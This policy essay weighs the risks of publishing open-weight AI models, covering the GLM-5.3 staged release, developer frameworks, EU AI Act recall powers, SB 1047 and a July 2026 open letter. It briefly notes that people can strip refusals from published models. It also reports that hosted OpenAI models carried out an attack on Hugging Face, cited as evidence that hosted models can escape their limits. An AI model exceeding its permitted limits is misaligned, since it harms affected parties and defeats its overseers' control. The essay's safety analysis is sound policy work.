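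Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement and give no figure for how much lower the threshold should be. One way to estimate the gap is from the share of harm that a host prevents by noticing abuse, banning users and withdrawing the model, which a test score doesn't capture. Suppose a host prevents two thirds of the harm this way, so that publication triples the harm at any given score, and that each extra 10 points on the test also triples it. The threshold for publication should then be 10 points lower. If the host prevents 95% of the harm, publication multiplies it by 20, and the threshold should be about 27 points lower (10 × log 20 / log 3). A host that supervises its users badly should use nearly the same threshold as a publisher. Refusals and filters should not count towards the gap, since they have already lowered the hosted score.

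The framework then sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights. The remaining risk has to be broadly acceptable for the model as shipped and for versions that other people might make, including maliciously fine-tuned ones.
- **Yellow:** the developer should restrict the release or carry it out in stages. It might host the model while it evaluates publication, or give access only to vetted researchers or for specific uses.
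- **Red:** the developer suspends or postpones the release until it has evaluated the model again.

The green condition is close to an inability claim. The yellow zone is harder to interpret because its options include staged release, and the last stage may be full publication. The developer then has no more control than if it had published the model on the first day. Staging therefore makes sense for a yellow model if the earlier stages could show that it belongs in the green zone, or if they give other people time to prepare.

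### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI announced on August 14 that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.AI had trained it to do this by having it practise in controlled environments.

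Z.AI had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before it widened access through its own service. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.AI limited the most sensitive hacking features to those partners and added safeguards that reject malicious requests. It also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) that Z.AI released the weights on August 28.

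Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of model weights. Concordia AI works with Z.AI, so he isn't neutral, but the delay was real and had a commercial cost.

It is less clear how much the delay improved safety. At the rate in the earlier example, where owners fixed half of the vulnerable computers every two months, about 85% would still be vulnerable after the two-week delay. The ledger may have helped more, because it showed maintainers which flaws to fix. But it can't cover flaws that people find later with the published weights and better scaffolds.

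Z.AI also described the two weeks as extra time for comprehensive safety evaluation. The evaluation would support an inability claim only if the evaluators had retrained the model and found that it still lacked the dangerous capability. That finding seems unlikely for hacking, since Z.AI delayed the weights because the model was already good at it. A better argument for publication would be that defenders would gain more than attackers, or that similar models were already public.

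The vetting and safeguards on Z.AI's service stopped limiting hostile users once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

One condition still applied after the two weeks. IT之家 reports that the licence requires organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before offering GLM-5.3 as a service. This covers the largest cloud companies, which serve many users and have strong reasons to obey a licence, but not smaller hosts or anyone running the model privately. Z.AI also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, which requires no such review.

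### What other developers' frameworks imply

Toh and Jain point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability levels that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. The security requirement rules out open release of models above those levels, even if a framework doesn't mention open weights, because a company can't protect weights from theft and also post them online.

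Google DeepMind's 2025 framework explains the difference by noting that someone who obtains the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the release of weights among the changes in deployment that can make an earlier assessment out of date, so a model that OpenAI has cleared for hosting may need a new assessment before its weights are published. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous before releasing it is consistent with this policy.

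Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 required the company to keep a high-risk model inside a small research team and to stop developing a critical-risk one. A model counted as critical-risk only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, which is a test of marginal risk. A dangerous model might therefore not qualify if other models or tools could enable the same catastrophe.

Written frameworks also don't guarantee published evidence. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note that Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models without publishing any assessment against its own framework, which didn't promise that assessments would be published. The French company Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, an odd choice for a company that releases open-weight models, since anyone who downloads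 a model can leave out the input filter.

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a shorter opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. One company can therefore decide that a model is too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equivalent after much less testing. An outsider can't tell whether the second company had better evidence or lower standards.

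### What a recall order can reach

The European Union's AI Act applies to both hosted and open-weight models, but it relaxes some documentation duties for models with public weights and a free licence. Models that pose "systemic risk" don't qualify for the relaxation, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. Tse and colleagues list the duties of providers of systemic-risk models, which include evaluation, adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents.

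The EU finalised a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies meet these duties. Özcan and colleagues say the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release, and puts more emphasis on safeguards before release and on warning downstream users. They also cite a report that Mistral had committed to it. Under the Code, a company has to protect a model's weights only until it publishes them. It doesn't have to protect them at all if a more capable model is already public, which is another use of marginal risk.

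Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as an attempt to get the system back from the organisations using it, or to disable its use.

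A host could comply with a recall within hours, but a provider that had published the weights couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded. Authorities could still act against companies in the EU that build products on the model. A recall order would therefore mostly affect businesses that already follow the law.

The Act might close the gap by treating people who modify a model as providers. Tse and colleagues explain that this happens when a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest an indicative threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so people who make the dangerous changes that are most common and need the least computation would usually fall below the threshold.

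California's legislature faced the same problem in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Early critics objected that nobody could shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers, and legislators narrowed the requirement to training runs, models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

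The bill's other duties would have gone further, requiring a developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor copies fine-tuned by others posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The original developer would have remained responsible for a copy until someone fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. This amounts to an inability claim with a stated attacker budget, which most company frameworks still lack.

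Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting in part that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether people would use them in high-risk settings. That objection is reasonable for hosted models, because the provider can choose the setting. A rule based on capability is easier to defend for developers who publish weights, since they have no control over where their models are used.

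### The United States, Britain and China

Toh and Jain recount that in 2024 a US Commerce Department agency concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them. President Biden's order required reports from developers of the largest models until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

The US government became involved again because of concern about hacking. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes a June 2026 order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the arrangement voluntary. Assessment before release is one of the few measures that work for both open and closed models, and it matters more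 for open weights because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. It would still have to cover retrained versions to be much help in judging the risk of publishing weights.

The administration also began to influence who could use hosted models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, July 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said officials were deciding which companies got the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves private releases.

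A list of permitted users only makes sense if the model stays hosted. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's unpublished framework a de facto licensing system and notes that it isn't clear which models it covers. If it covers open-weight models and limits who may have them, it would effectively ban publishing them.

In September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. Crowell & Moring's list of its commitments includes internal controls to monitor models "during training and deployment". A company can do this for a model it hosts, but if it publishes the weights, it can monitor only the training and its own copies. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February 2027.

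Washington has tightened its controls on chips. In November 2026, it restricted remote access to advanced American chips to make it harder for China to train its best models, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). This may delay new Chinese models, including open-weight ones, but it doesn't affect weights that are already public. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what any AI legislation would look like.

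Britain relies mainly on testing by its AI Security Institute. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no British rules aimed at advanced open-weight models and expected an AI bill that year. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say the rules focus mostly on content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on testing for dangerous abilities. The rules regulate services offered to the public in China, so they bind a host but generally not someone who runs downloaded weights privately. Newer guidance from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, covers downloaded models. Tse and colleagues report that the committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses, and tell users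 which security responsibilities they take on when they download a model.

### The letter of July 2026

Soon after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Trump administration officials were reported to be weighing restrictions on Chinese models, according to PPC Land. On July 24, an open letter urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies among the signatories that day, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. The letter had 77 signatories within days and more than 270 by August 3, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google, Meta and OpenAI signed it.

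The signatories concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition, arguing that open weights let small companies and universities use advanced AI without training a model, and protect customers from depending on one supplier. They also argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that many independent testers will find flaws that one company would miss. In their view, closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

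The attack on Hugging Face that month supports some of this. OpenAI's models carried it out, and Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, argues that this counts against a "walled garden" approach. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on Anthropic's models had misclassified its work as an attack. The episode is good evidence that hosted models can escape their limits and that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse. It is weaker evidence for publishing dangerous models, because developers can't enforce limits on a model once it is published.

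The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is sensible for a hosted model, because its host can restrict it after the first serious case. But by the time someone has demonstrated harm from an open-weight model, copies of it are on thousands of computers.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the letter's most prominent holdout. In his reply, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He thought forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but do little about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against companies that train models on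 their rivals' outputs at industrial scale, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

He disagreed with the signatories about defence. In biology, he feared that a capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic-level virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. He thought testing should settle whether attackers or defenders gain more, and that the testing would need to be global and include China.

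When testers give open and closed models the same tests, the result depends on which version of each model they examine. If they test models as shipped, an open-weight model could pass because of refusals that people will remove in minutes. If they test every model without its safeguards and apply one threshold, they ignore the protection that a good host provides. Tse and colleagues' approach avoids both problems by measuring each model as people will be able to use it. Tests of a model can't show how fast hospitals or vaccine makers would respond, so they could settle only part of the disagreement about defence.

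Both sides have money at stake because Anthropic sells access to closed models while Nvidia and the cloud companies profit when customers run open ones. The Next Web finds Anthropic's position ironic, since the company argued in June against the export order on Fable 5, partly on the grounds that other models offered the same capability. Mishcon de Reya objects that Amodei's concern about China is a view about which states should have powerful AI, not a safety argument. That objection applies more to his case for chip controls than to his case for testing.

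Amodei also mentioned research on modular training, which might reduce the conflict. This method aims to concentrate a dangerous ability in one part of a model, so that the developer can withhold that part and publish the rest. Tse and colleagues say that researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale.

### Tiers of access

Several researchers want to replace the choice between open and closed models with a series of steps. Toh and Jain propose three tiers. Models for learning would have open weights and capabilities limited "by design". Models for research and business would be subject to registration and monitoring that tighten as capability rises, and some could still have open weights. Models for the most demanding work could not have open weights, and vetted organisations would use them through hosted services that record each user's identity.

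An independent body would assign each model to a tier based on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of its field, and its purpose and safety record. Each model would go in the highest tier that any of these indicated, so a developer couldn't get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational.

The autonomy criterion works badly for open weights. Toh and Jain's scale runs from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources and create other agents. Much of that difference lies in the scaffold, which anyone who has the weights can replace. As Toh and Jain recognise elsewhere in the paper, a published model that only answers prompts might become a long-running agent the next day. Assessors would have to rate the model by the most autonomy anyone could realistically give it.

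A second problem is how to define the frontier. If the top tier covers models near the current frontier, a model will drop out of it when newer ones appear, even though it can do as much harm as before. If the tier covers models above a fixed level of danger, more ordinary models will enter it as the technology improves, and the benefits of open weights will shrink. Toh and Jain describe the tier in both ways. They want tests of dangerous abilities to decide most of the boundary cases, which fits the second definition better. That definition is also the more cautious of the two.

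Özcan and colleagues suggest another intermediate step, in which only verified users could download some weights, and only for approved purposes. This keeps more of the benefits than hosting does, because researchers could study and alter the model on their own machines. But any recipient could leak the weights or have them stolen. If each of 1,000 organisations has a 0.1% chance of this in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 63%. With 20 organisations, it is about 2%. Controlled downloads can therefore support an opportunity claim only if there are few recipients and they protect the weights about as well as the developer would.

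Any system of tiers also needs developers in different countries to join. Toh and Jain compare the body they want with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. Companies follow those standards voluntarily because otherwise their products wouldn't work with other companies' products. A developer that ignored an access tier wouldn't lose compatibility and might attract users from competitors that complied. Governments would probably have to enforce the tiers, and China and the United States would both have to take part. Z.AI's decision to delay GLM-5.3 is a small sign that Chinese developers may accept some restraint, though Z.AI chose the terms itself and the delay lasted only two weeks.
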